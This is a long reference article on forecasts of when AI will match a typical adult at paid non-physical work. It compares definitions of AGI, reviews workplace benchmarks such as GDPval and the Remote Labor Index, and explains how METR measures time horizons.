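# When AI will match a typical adult at commercial tasks: the forecasts for 2027 to 2028 and the later ones

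## What "as good as a typical adult at paid work" means

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will do most paid, non-physical work about as well as people do differ by decades. The investor Nathan Benaich predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, for 2027 (Lee, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects it in 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). The median expert on a large forecasting panel answered 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gave a combined date of 2116 for the automation of every occupation.

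The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are dating different events. Benaich gave no definition with his 2027 forecast, and Lee asks how anyone will judge it a year later. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester declared that AGI had already arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, but its definition requires only that AI work effectively within one domain and under close supervision.

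### The thresholds, roughly from lowest to highest

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses one of the less demanding definitions. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do", nearly the same words he had used earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast. This doesn't require new scientific theories or symphonies, which Legg reserves for full AGI, but it does require a wide range of abilities. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he proposes a test in which the system must first pass the whole range of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then search for a weak point for months, and the system passes if they find none.

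Legg's colleague Hassabis sets a harder standard for AGI, which he says must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes an "Einstein Test" he has suggested, in which a system is trained only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity unaided. Legg's even odds on minimal AGI by 2028 probably don't agree with Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029, because Legg expects full AGI only three to six years after the minimal kind.

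*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a better-defined person. It defines AGI as a system that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning the abilities that one such adult often has, not the pooled knowledge of all educated people.

Neither definition mentions a job, but Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues compared machines with paid workers in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). In late 2019, they asked machine-learning researchers when machines would be "collectively able to perform almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)" of economic relevance, and do so "better than the median human paid to do that task". The word "collectively" allows a different machine for each task, so no single system needs general ability. The word "paid" means that machines are compared with people who have training and practice. The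 median person paid to draft a contract, for example, knows some law, unlike the median adult.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a stricter standard. For the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The human standard is fixed at its 2025 level so that it doesn't rise as professionals start to work with AI. Because the definition covers every such occupation, a system that outperformed 90% of lawyers, analysts and programmers but only half of translators would not qualify.

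The two highest thresholds come from the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and Grace and colleagues kept them when they surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines can do every task without human help, and do it better and at lower cost than people. Full automation of labour is reached when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions cover physical work but exclude anything that depends on being human, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

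As defined, full automation is barely harder than HLMI, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Yet the researchers surveyed dated HLMI to 2047, some seventy years before full automation. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but suggest, among other things, that respondents may have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have considered what employers would have machines do instead of what machines could do. Even specialists get the definition wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites this gap but describes HLMI as the ability to practise most professions as well as a typical human, a far lower bar than the one respondents read.

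The differences are easier to see in a specific job. A bookkeeper at a small firm enters invoices, matches them to the bank statement, runs the payroll, chases missing receipts, closes the accounts each month and explains the figures to the owner.

| Threshold | What it would require in her case |
|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | All the ordinary mental work she brings to the desk: reading an invoice, noticing a bill that came twice, writing a polite reminder, remembering in May what the owner said in April. Whether her training in accounts counts as something people "typically" can do is unclear. |
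| Well-educated adult | Full marks on tests of mathematics, reading, memory and so on. No test covers her accounting software or the finer points of payroll tax. |
| Median person paid for the task | Better work than a middling bookkeeper's on each task, by separate programs if need be. Some of her tasks could still fall into the tenth that machines may fail. |
| 90th-percentile professional | Better work than nine in ten bookkeepers on at least 90% of the desk tasks, at no more than five times the cost, and the same in every other desk occupation. |
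| HLMI | Every task, including carrying the box of receipts up from the cellar, better and for less money than she does it. |
| Full automation of labour | Machines that could take over her whole job, and also the surgeon's and the electrician's, better and for less money. |

The order is only approximate. A system that forgot everything overnight might still meet the median-worker standard, which allows failure on nearly one task in ten. It would surely not qualify as minimal AGI, which allows no gaps.

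### A working definition

This reference uses its own definition, the *typical-adult threshold*, because none of these events is quite what people mean when they ask about ordinary commercial work. AI reaches the threshold when it does most paid tasks that need no physical work at least as well as a typical adult paid to do them. The definition is closest to the wording of Zhang and colleagues, but it leaves out physical tasks, requires "most" tasks rather than more than 90%, and only requires AI to equal the typical adult. Each change makes the threshold easier to reach, so a consistent forecaster should date it no later than the event in the 2019 survey, and earlier than LEAP's AGI, HLMI or full automation. How it compares with Legg's threshold is less clear, for the reason given above.

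The comparison is with people paid for the task because, as Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*, employers do not hire at random. By Todd's account, researchers at Google DeepMind also compared AI with skilled people in 2023, calling a system "competent AGI" if it reached the 50th percentile of them across a wide range of non-physical tasks and "expert AGI" if it reached the 90th. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is also about jobs but adds autonomy. Todd reads it as the point at which one would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job.

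Legg had written of doing better than typical humans on virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that any typical-human standard is too low. Nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person at arithmetic, he replied, because people expect a machine to do what they ask every time. He added that a general intelligence should also recognise what it cannot do. The objection is weaker when the comparison is with a paid bookkeeper rather than an untrained person, because the bookkeeper's employer already knows and accepts her error rate. But it does show that "as well as" has to cover how often the work goes wrong, and not only how good it can be.

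### Turning "adult" into a score

Hendrycks and colleagues went further than the others by defining AGI with a score out of 100. They started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrow ones. The team chose ten broad abilities, specified tests for the narrow abilities under each, and made each broad ability worth 10 points. A system that scores 100 is AGI by their definition. They applied the tests to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

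| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (new problems) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding information in mind) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (learning from experience) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recall without invention) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
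| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The gain from 27% to 57% is large but very uneven. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The scores also depend partly on judgement, because the authors specify the tasks but leave people to grade the answers, and two careful graders could reach different totals. In August 2026, the page that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed no score later than GPT-5's, so the 57% is for a model from August 2025, not the systems on sale now.

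In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott (2025) assessed how hard it would be to gain the missing points in each ability. They judged that ordinary research and engineering would close most of the gaps. On one set of spatial puzzles, for instance, the score had risen from 43.8% for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, to 70.8% for GPT-5, against a human average of 88.9%. Only long-term memory storage seemed to them to need a breakthrough, about as large as the one that produced the first "reasoning" models in 2024. Khoja put the chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Todd also expects later models to score higher, particularly on memory, but he suspects that even 100% would not amount to AGI, since some abilities are hard to test.

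A more basic objection is that doing well on cognitive tests is different from doing a job. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this. They describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and do not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation. The tests measure some abilities that a given job may not need. GPT-5, for example, lost two points for rhythm and musical judgement, which bookkeepers don't use. The tests also leave out the specialised know-how that people are paid for, so even a perfect score would not show that an AI has it.

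The authors acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to about 51%. The authors warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% and still be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Users can work around a model's missing memory by giving it long documents each time, and around its unreliable recall by attaching a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and refuse to count them as the real ability. An employer has no reason to be so strict, because if the accounts are right, it hardly matters whether the system remembered a supplier or looked it up. But Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that such workarounds fail on tasks that build on days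 or weeks of accumulated context. That claim matters commercially because a good deal of paid work is of that kind, and it can be tested.

### Able to do it, worth buying, in use

Discussions of AI and jobs often conflate three events: AI can do a task, AI does it reliably and cheaply enough that a firm would want to buy it, and firms have handed the task over to AI. The typical-adult threshold concerns ability but includes the reliability of a typical worker, so it falls between the first event and the second.

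The gap between the first and the second can be large. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, collecting over 60,000 judgements. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, they project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at "minimally sufficient quality".

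If the bookkeeper's month consists of twenty such tasks and failures are independent, a system with a 70% success rate gets through fewer than one month in a thousand without a failure. At 88%, it gets through about one month in thirteen, and at 97%, a little over half. Real failures cluster, and someone usually checks the work, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest why a system that succeeds at most tasks may still need a person working alongside it, whose time should be included in the cost. Minimally sufficient work may also fall short of what a typical bookkeeper delivers.

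The definitions also differ on price. A system could meet LEAP's definition of AGI while costing five times as much as the bookkeeper, and few small firms would buy it at that price. HLMI requires the machine to be cheaper than human workers. When Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers about single tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in under a year if it chose to, so a milestone could count as feasible before anyone had a product to sell.

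Adoption comes later still, and careful forecasters date it separately. One forecast discussed by commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It separately estimates how long AI would then take to spread into half of those jobs, with a central estimate of less than ten years. One commenter multiplied the odds and got a one in sixteen chance of AI replacing half of knowledge-work positions by 2030, which implies a one in four chance of AI spreading that quickly once it is capable. These are informal guesses, but the method is sound. By these estimates, reading "25% by 2027" as a forecast about employment overstates the odds by a factor of four, even with three extra years allowed.

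### Why coding and AI research have thresholds of their own

Several of the best-known forecasts date other milestones instead of AGI or paid work in general. Todd lists a series of milestones used by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. One is an automated coder, which can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI, replacing its whole software engineering staff. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of the company's AI research and development. A milestone much further along is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

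These forecasters single out coding and research because AI that does AI research could speed up the development of better AI, which Todd thinks could soon lead to fully general AI. He puts the chance that AI can automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%. The first two milestones require professional work of a very high standard in one industry, but they don't require AI to do the work of bookkeepers, estate agents or school administrators. In 2026, Todd judged that the leading models could handle coding tasks of several hours at expert level, but did worse than nearly everyone at running projects longer than about two days, navigating simple websites, and dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, all of which are part of a bookkeeper's work.

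An automated coder could arrive before or after AI reaches the typical-adult threshold, so a forecast date for one is not a forecast date for the other. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", a system that runs the whole cycle of AI research without human input, and say that Recursive AI may arrive before or after AGI. To extend a coding forecast to the rest of the economy, forecasters must also estimate how quickly automated research would produce the missing abilities, and much of the disagreement among such forecasts comes from that estimate.

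### The most likely year and the middle year

Two forecasters with identical beliefs can also announce different dates if one reports the modal date, the single most likely year, and the other reports the median date, the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Suppose both give the event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 45% later than that or never. The modal date is 2027, provided that no later year gets as much as 20%. The median date is 2030, because the cumulative probability is 47% at the end of 2029 and 55% at the end of 2030.

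The modal date is the earliest here because the probability is highest at the start and then declines over many years. A newspaper could truthfully report that this person thinks 2027 is the most likely year, even though they give it only a 20% chance. The median also leaves out information, since it stays at 2030 whether the remaining 45% falls in the 2030s or in the next century. Some medians are also conditional, such as LEAP's 2050, which assumes that AGI by the panel's definition arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and without the assumption the median year would be later.

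## How AI performs on paid work today

Several research groups have given AI systems paid work to do and asked people who know the work to judge the results. In 2026, AI matched experienced professionals on one of these tests and passed about two-fifths of the projects on another. On a third test, no model met the standard that an employer sets for its own staff. The tests cover very different amounts of a job, which explains much of the difference in results.

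### Text tasks from across the economy

Mertens and colleagues at MIT have the widest sample. They started with the 18,786 tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might save a worker at least 10% of the time. That left 11,768 tasks, about 63%, and the team has results for 6,648 of them so far. GPT-5 then turned the task descriptions into concrete cases of about 150 words that included all the information needed for an answer. The team gave these cases to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and limited answers to 700 words.

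The judges were American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each first confirmed that a case was realistic and typical of the job, then scored five answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A 7 means that the answer meets the minimum requirements, so a manager could use it as it stands. An 8 means that it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it is better. Across all models and cases, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The team threw out and recollected about 43% of the initial data because respondents had failed attention checks, given implausible task lengths or rushed.

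A score of 8 is the closest of these scores to the typical-adult threshold. The 49.7% figure includes small models and models from 2023, so the best models of 2025 probably gave answers of average-worker quality in more than half the cases. Taken literally, this means AI has already done most of these tasks as well as a typical worker. But GPT-4 had screened out the tasks a language model could not help with, and someone had already gathered and written down the background to every case. The AI never had to open a file, navigate a program or ask a colleague a question, and Mertens and colleagues list these omissions among the study's limits. For example, a case based on the bookkeeper's work might supply an overdue invoice and ask for a polite reminder, but it would leave out the hour she spent finding out that the invoice was overdue.

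The success rate at the minimum standard varied somewhat by kind of job, from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the sample covers only the part of the job that involves text. The rate was 63.9% for office and administrative tasks and 56% for management tasks.

Mertens and colleagues also examined whether AI takes over work suddenly or gradually, and their results point to gradual change. When a task took ten times as long, the success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower. For the best models of spring 2024, the fitted rates ran from 67% on tasks of about six minutes to 44% on tasks of about five days. Newer models did better by a similar amount at every length, a pattern the team calls a rising tide. Success should fall much more steeply with length if a long task is a chain of steps in which one bad error ruins the result. A slightly better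 model would then manage a whole band of tasks at which earlier models nearly always failed, which the team calls a crashing wave.

This slope is about a quarter as steep as the one the research group METR found for software and research tasks, which is the basis of its time horizons (the length of task a model can complete). Mertens and colleagues reran METR's data without the shortest tasks and still got a steep slope. They also calculated that their respondents would have to misjudge task lengths by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the gap, which they think is implausible. They suspect that the difference comes from the kind of work. It may also matter that even a "five-day task" in their sample has a background that fits into 150 words and a result that fits into 700. They point out that the word limit on answers should lower performance most on long tasks. The short, complete briefing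 probably helps most on long tasks, because it removes much of what makes five days of real work hard, such as keeping track of what people decided on Monday.

In their projection, which they revised in July 2026, Mertens and colleagues assume that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) keep growing by a constant factor. On tasks of an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% to 70% in the five quarters to summer 2025, so the odds grew from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of about 1.56. At that pace, the success rate would reach about 88% at the end of 2028 and 93% in the third quarter of 2030. The success rate on five-day tasks, which started at 44%, would be about 79% at the end of 2028.

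Those figures are for minimally sufficient work. For work of at least average quality, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 85% to 96% by 2030, and near-perfect rates only around 2035. They describe all these projections as upper bounds because they assume that progress continues at its recent pace, even though computing power is becoming harder and more expensive to scale up. The newest model in their data is from August 2025, so the study cannot show whether the models of 2026 followed the same trend.

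### Professional work compared blind

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses longer tasks and more experienced judges. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a finished product that takes an expert seven hours on average to produce.

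For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation received the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. Each comparison took over an hour. The main figure is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with the human's. When the paper appeared in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%. This was already close to parity, since two equally good professionals would each win or tie at least half the time. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had reached parity by February 2026 and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably doing better.

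Judgements of this kind are noisy. Two expert graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons, and the blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts most often preferred the human's work because the model had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 followed instructions better but was marked down for formatting, and over half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a general prompt to check its work and look at its own layouts, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Failures that a better prompt can fix are unlikely to delay automation for long.

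It matters more that the models received the full context of every task at the start, because people at work often have to find out what the task is. The models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context. The study also left out work that depends on talking to other people, on a company's own software or on know-how that nobody has written down. For the bookkeeper, this would exclude chasing receipts, explaining the figures to the owner and perhaps using the payroll program.

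### Complete freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 whole projects, most of them commissions on the freelance platform Upwork. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers, added some from elsewhere, and kept those that passed several rounds of checks. The projects cover fields including architecture, product design, video, audio, game development and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

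An AI agent receives the brief and the files and delivers what it can. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The work passes if a majority judge that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

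At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5%, or six projects. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard of the data company that helped to build the test, breaks down the early failures. In 45.6% of them the work was simply poor, sometimes childlike. In 35.7% it was incomplete, with missing files or videos that broke off early. Others had corrupt files or contradicted themselves, for example with a house that changed shape from one view to the next. (Some projects failed in more than one way.)

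Scores then rose quickly. The table combines the launch result, the July figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the 10 November ranking reproduced in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

| System | Projects passed | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | July 2026 |
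| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | July 2026 |
| Gemini Argon 4 | 17.1% | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | November 2026 |

According to Welingelichte Kringen, when the Center announced the November result it said that the score doubles every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling time is right, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, or about four doublings, in a little over a year. But without one model, Fable 5.2, the best score would be 21.3% and the doubling time about four months. Welingelichte Kringen also points out that the doublings must end soon, because no score can exceed 100%. With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 41% by about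 six points either way.

Part of the improvement comes from better conditions. Agents could spend up to $30 on each project at launch, according to Scale AI. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. The agents worked on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, which the Center found especially useful. The Center has not yet studied how much the larger budgets contributed. A firm could set up its agents the same way, so the scores are a fair guide to what AI can do. The early scores, though, probably understated what the 2025 models could do.

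Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, based on only 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that the US government had restricted access to the model before evaluators could grade the rest. The score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed every remaining project.

A score of 41.3% is nearer to parity with the freelancers than it sounds, because parity is about 50%. Mazeika and colleagues also rate the systems on an Elo scale, the kind used for chess players, and fix the human work at 1,000. A system that won or tied half its comparisons with the professionals would also score about 1,000. But two workers with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. A freelancer who is slightly worse than a rival on half her projects will still find clients, while an agent that does half its projects well and leaves files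 out of the other half needs someone to check all its work.

Checking the work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it agreed with the human pass rate for earlier models. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such errors arise. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right software, which is the kind of computer use that AI agents are worst at. Scores for paid work that rely on AI graders may therefore be too high, especially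 for the newest models.

### Why the two tests disagreed

In October 2025, the best models matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks but on only one in forty freelance projects. Different pass marks explain little of this gap, because both tests require the AI's work to be as good as a professional's. The freelance test is somewhat stricter, since the work must also be good enough to give a client, and the evaluators know which version is the professional's.

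The length of the work doesn't explain much either. The freelance projects take longer on average, but the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on them stays flat or rises slightly as they get longer. That is closer to the MIT data, where success falls gently with length, than to METR's, where it falls steeply. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a trained person can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours.

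The kind of work is a better explanation. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on tasks shared by many professions, such as writing, web search and administration, and language models were already good at these. The freelance projects include floor plans, animations and 3D models, which an agent has to open, inspect and correct in professional software. The parts of a project also have to match, for example the floor plan with the measurements and the picture with the floor plan, so one fault can make an otherwise good project fail. According to Welingelichte Kringen, projects with many interdependent files were still the hardest in November, and programming work often failed too.

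The two tests differ only in degree, though. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews both, along with a third test, APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect better scores to go along with greater usefulness, but they consider the tasks in all three too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession. Much of the work in a salaried job is deciding what needs to be done, which a freelancer's client has already decided and written down.

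The freelance results also complicate the picture of a rising tide, because the share of projects passed jumped from 17.9% to 41.3% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. In both sets of data, success hardly depends on the length of a task, but that is compatible with a sudden improvement at every length. Mertens and colleagues had only about five quarters of data on the pace of improvement, so the steady pace they found is weak evidence that later models will improve steadily too.

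### A researcher tests AI on his own job

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at the research institute Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do three tasks from his and his colleagues' work, giving up some rigour to get closer to a real job. He chose tasks he expected to be hard for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. He then estimated when AI would succeed, which meant producing a result he would actually use.

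| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for a complex economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments from staff | A readable draft with so many small faults that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
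| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter platform Substack | Main text copied to Substack, with made-up footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Building the website is a well-defined software task that would take a person several days, so Ho could base his forecast on the trend in time horizons. He found no trend to extend for the article and admits he is guessing. He expects slower progress there, partly because good writing is hard to score and partly because AI companies have less to gain from it. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000.

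AI did worst at moving the article, which takes Ho about two hours of dull work. One agent could not reliably copy and paste. Another did better, but at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers. An employer would have to weigh the harm from such a mistake against many hours of saved labour.

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job by 2029, even if all three dates are right. When AI takes over one part of the work, people move to the parts that remain, and some of those are hard to foresee. If AI became better at preparing questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the scarce skill would be following up on a guest's answer. He thinks forecasters who reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will do it will tend to be too early. He guesses that AI will be doing large parts of his present work between 2027 and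 2029, and that the job will last "a handful more years" after that.

His colleagues later turned the idea into a regular test. Hong, Burnham and Bye collected tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged AI by the standards the staff apply to each other (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves. In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points. In a follow-up, Hong tested six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of general capability, and found that none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

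A model can earn two-thirds of the points and still produce nothing an employer would use. A report with sound analysis and one invented figure gets most of the marks, but someone has to find the figure before the report can be used. Mazeika and colleagues gave up on checklists for the same reason. The results are consistent with the low odds that Ho gave for 2026, although the later tests cover a wider range of work than his three tasks. Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work, so its standard may be higher than the typical-adult threshold, which only requires AI to match a middling worker.

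People who try the newest models on work they choose themselves are often more impressed. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard into a game console. Without public instructions, the model worked out how the device functioned and wrote six playable games on its first attempt. When asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. Its weaknesses are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. The post calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It makes clear that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

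### From test scores to workplaces

AI's economic effects have been modest compared with the rise in its test scores. Ho called them muted in February 2026, and in October Hong and colleagues still thought that AI's economic impact was growing more slowly than the number of tests on which it beats people. They attributed this partly to the tests themselves, because researchers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train their models to do well on the tests.

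The freelance market is a good place to look for early effects because a client can give the next project to AI without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that clients wanted AI used in more kinds of work. AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. That suggests some clients are paying people to work with AI, but it does not show whether freelancers as a whole are getting more or less work. Both companies also have an interest in good news.

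The Netherlands has 1.2 million self-employed people, 62,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to official statistics cited by Welingelichte Kringen. The number fell mainly because the authorities have become stricter about employees posing as contractors. Among young people in creative and language occupations, it fell from 13,000 to 11,000. The statistics office does not say whether AI contributed.

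A higher score doesn't necessarily change what clients do, partly because of cost. Suppose a client has an AI agent try every project first and hires a freelancer whenever the agent fails. If each attempt costs $150, the cap for Fable 5, the client saves money only when the chance of success multiplied by the freelancer's price is more than $150. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, the freelancer would have to charge more than about $950. At Fable 5.2's 41.3%, with the same budget, the threshold is about $363, still well above the median price of $200. Attempts may cost less than the cap, but the client also has to spend time checking the work.

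Mazeika and colleagues' measure of savings looks more favourable because it counts the agent's cost only on projects the agent completes. A client who doesn't know in advance which projects those are has to pay for the failures too. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues considered a more realistic arrangement, in which an expert tries the model, reviews the result and does the work personally if no attempt is good enough. They found that this could save time and money, as one would expect when the model's work is as good as an expert's about half the time.

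Workplaces have changed less than the scores. Two common explanations are that AI may still be unable to do important parts of most jobs, and that firms may be slow to reorganise around what it can already do. As precedents for slow adaptation, Patwardhan and colleagues mention electricity and computers, which took years or decades to spread because rules, habits and procedures had to change. Mertens and colleagues add that connecting a model to a firm's own information can be expensive, particularly for small firms, and that regulation sometimes forbids it.

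The tests at Epoch help to separate the two explanations, because its staff study AI for a living and were trying to make the automation work. Hong still found no model that met their standard. The Remote Labor Index also removes most organisational obstacles, and the best agent fails 59% of the projects. Missing abilities therefore explain a good part of the gap in late 2026. Slow learning by users may explain some of it too. Ho spent no more than an hour on each of his tasks, and he thinks heavier users could get more out of the same models.

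The explanations also overlap. The MIT study and GDPval suggest that a firm will often get usable work if it collects all the background to a task and writes it into the prompt. If a firm has not done this, one could say that the firm is slow to adapt or that the AI cannot find the background itself. Under the typical-adult threshold, the second description applies, because the threshold compares AI with a paid worker. The bookkeeper is expected to find out which receipts are missing, so an AI that needs someone else to find out first is not yet doing her job.

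Slow adoption may account for more of the gap from now on. Fable 5.2's score on the freelance projects was only weeks old at the start of December 2026, so few employers can have reorganised their work around that level of performance.

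## Projecting measured trends forward

To predict a date from test scores, a forecaster needs a measure that has risen steadily for years and can keep rising. Percentage scores, such as those on the Remote Labor Index, soon approach their maximum of 100%. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, devised a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. Many forecasts for 2027 and 2028 start from it.

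### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To calculate it, METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. The suite it used until late 2026 has 228 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take seconds, and the longest take more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors with about five years' experience do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which reduces the effect of a single very slow attempt. Where it has no reliable times, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

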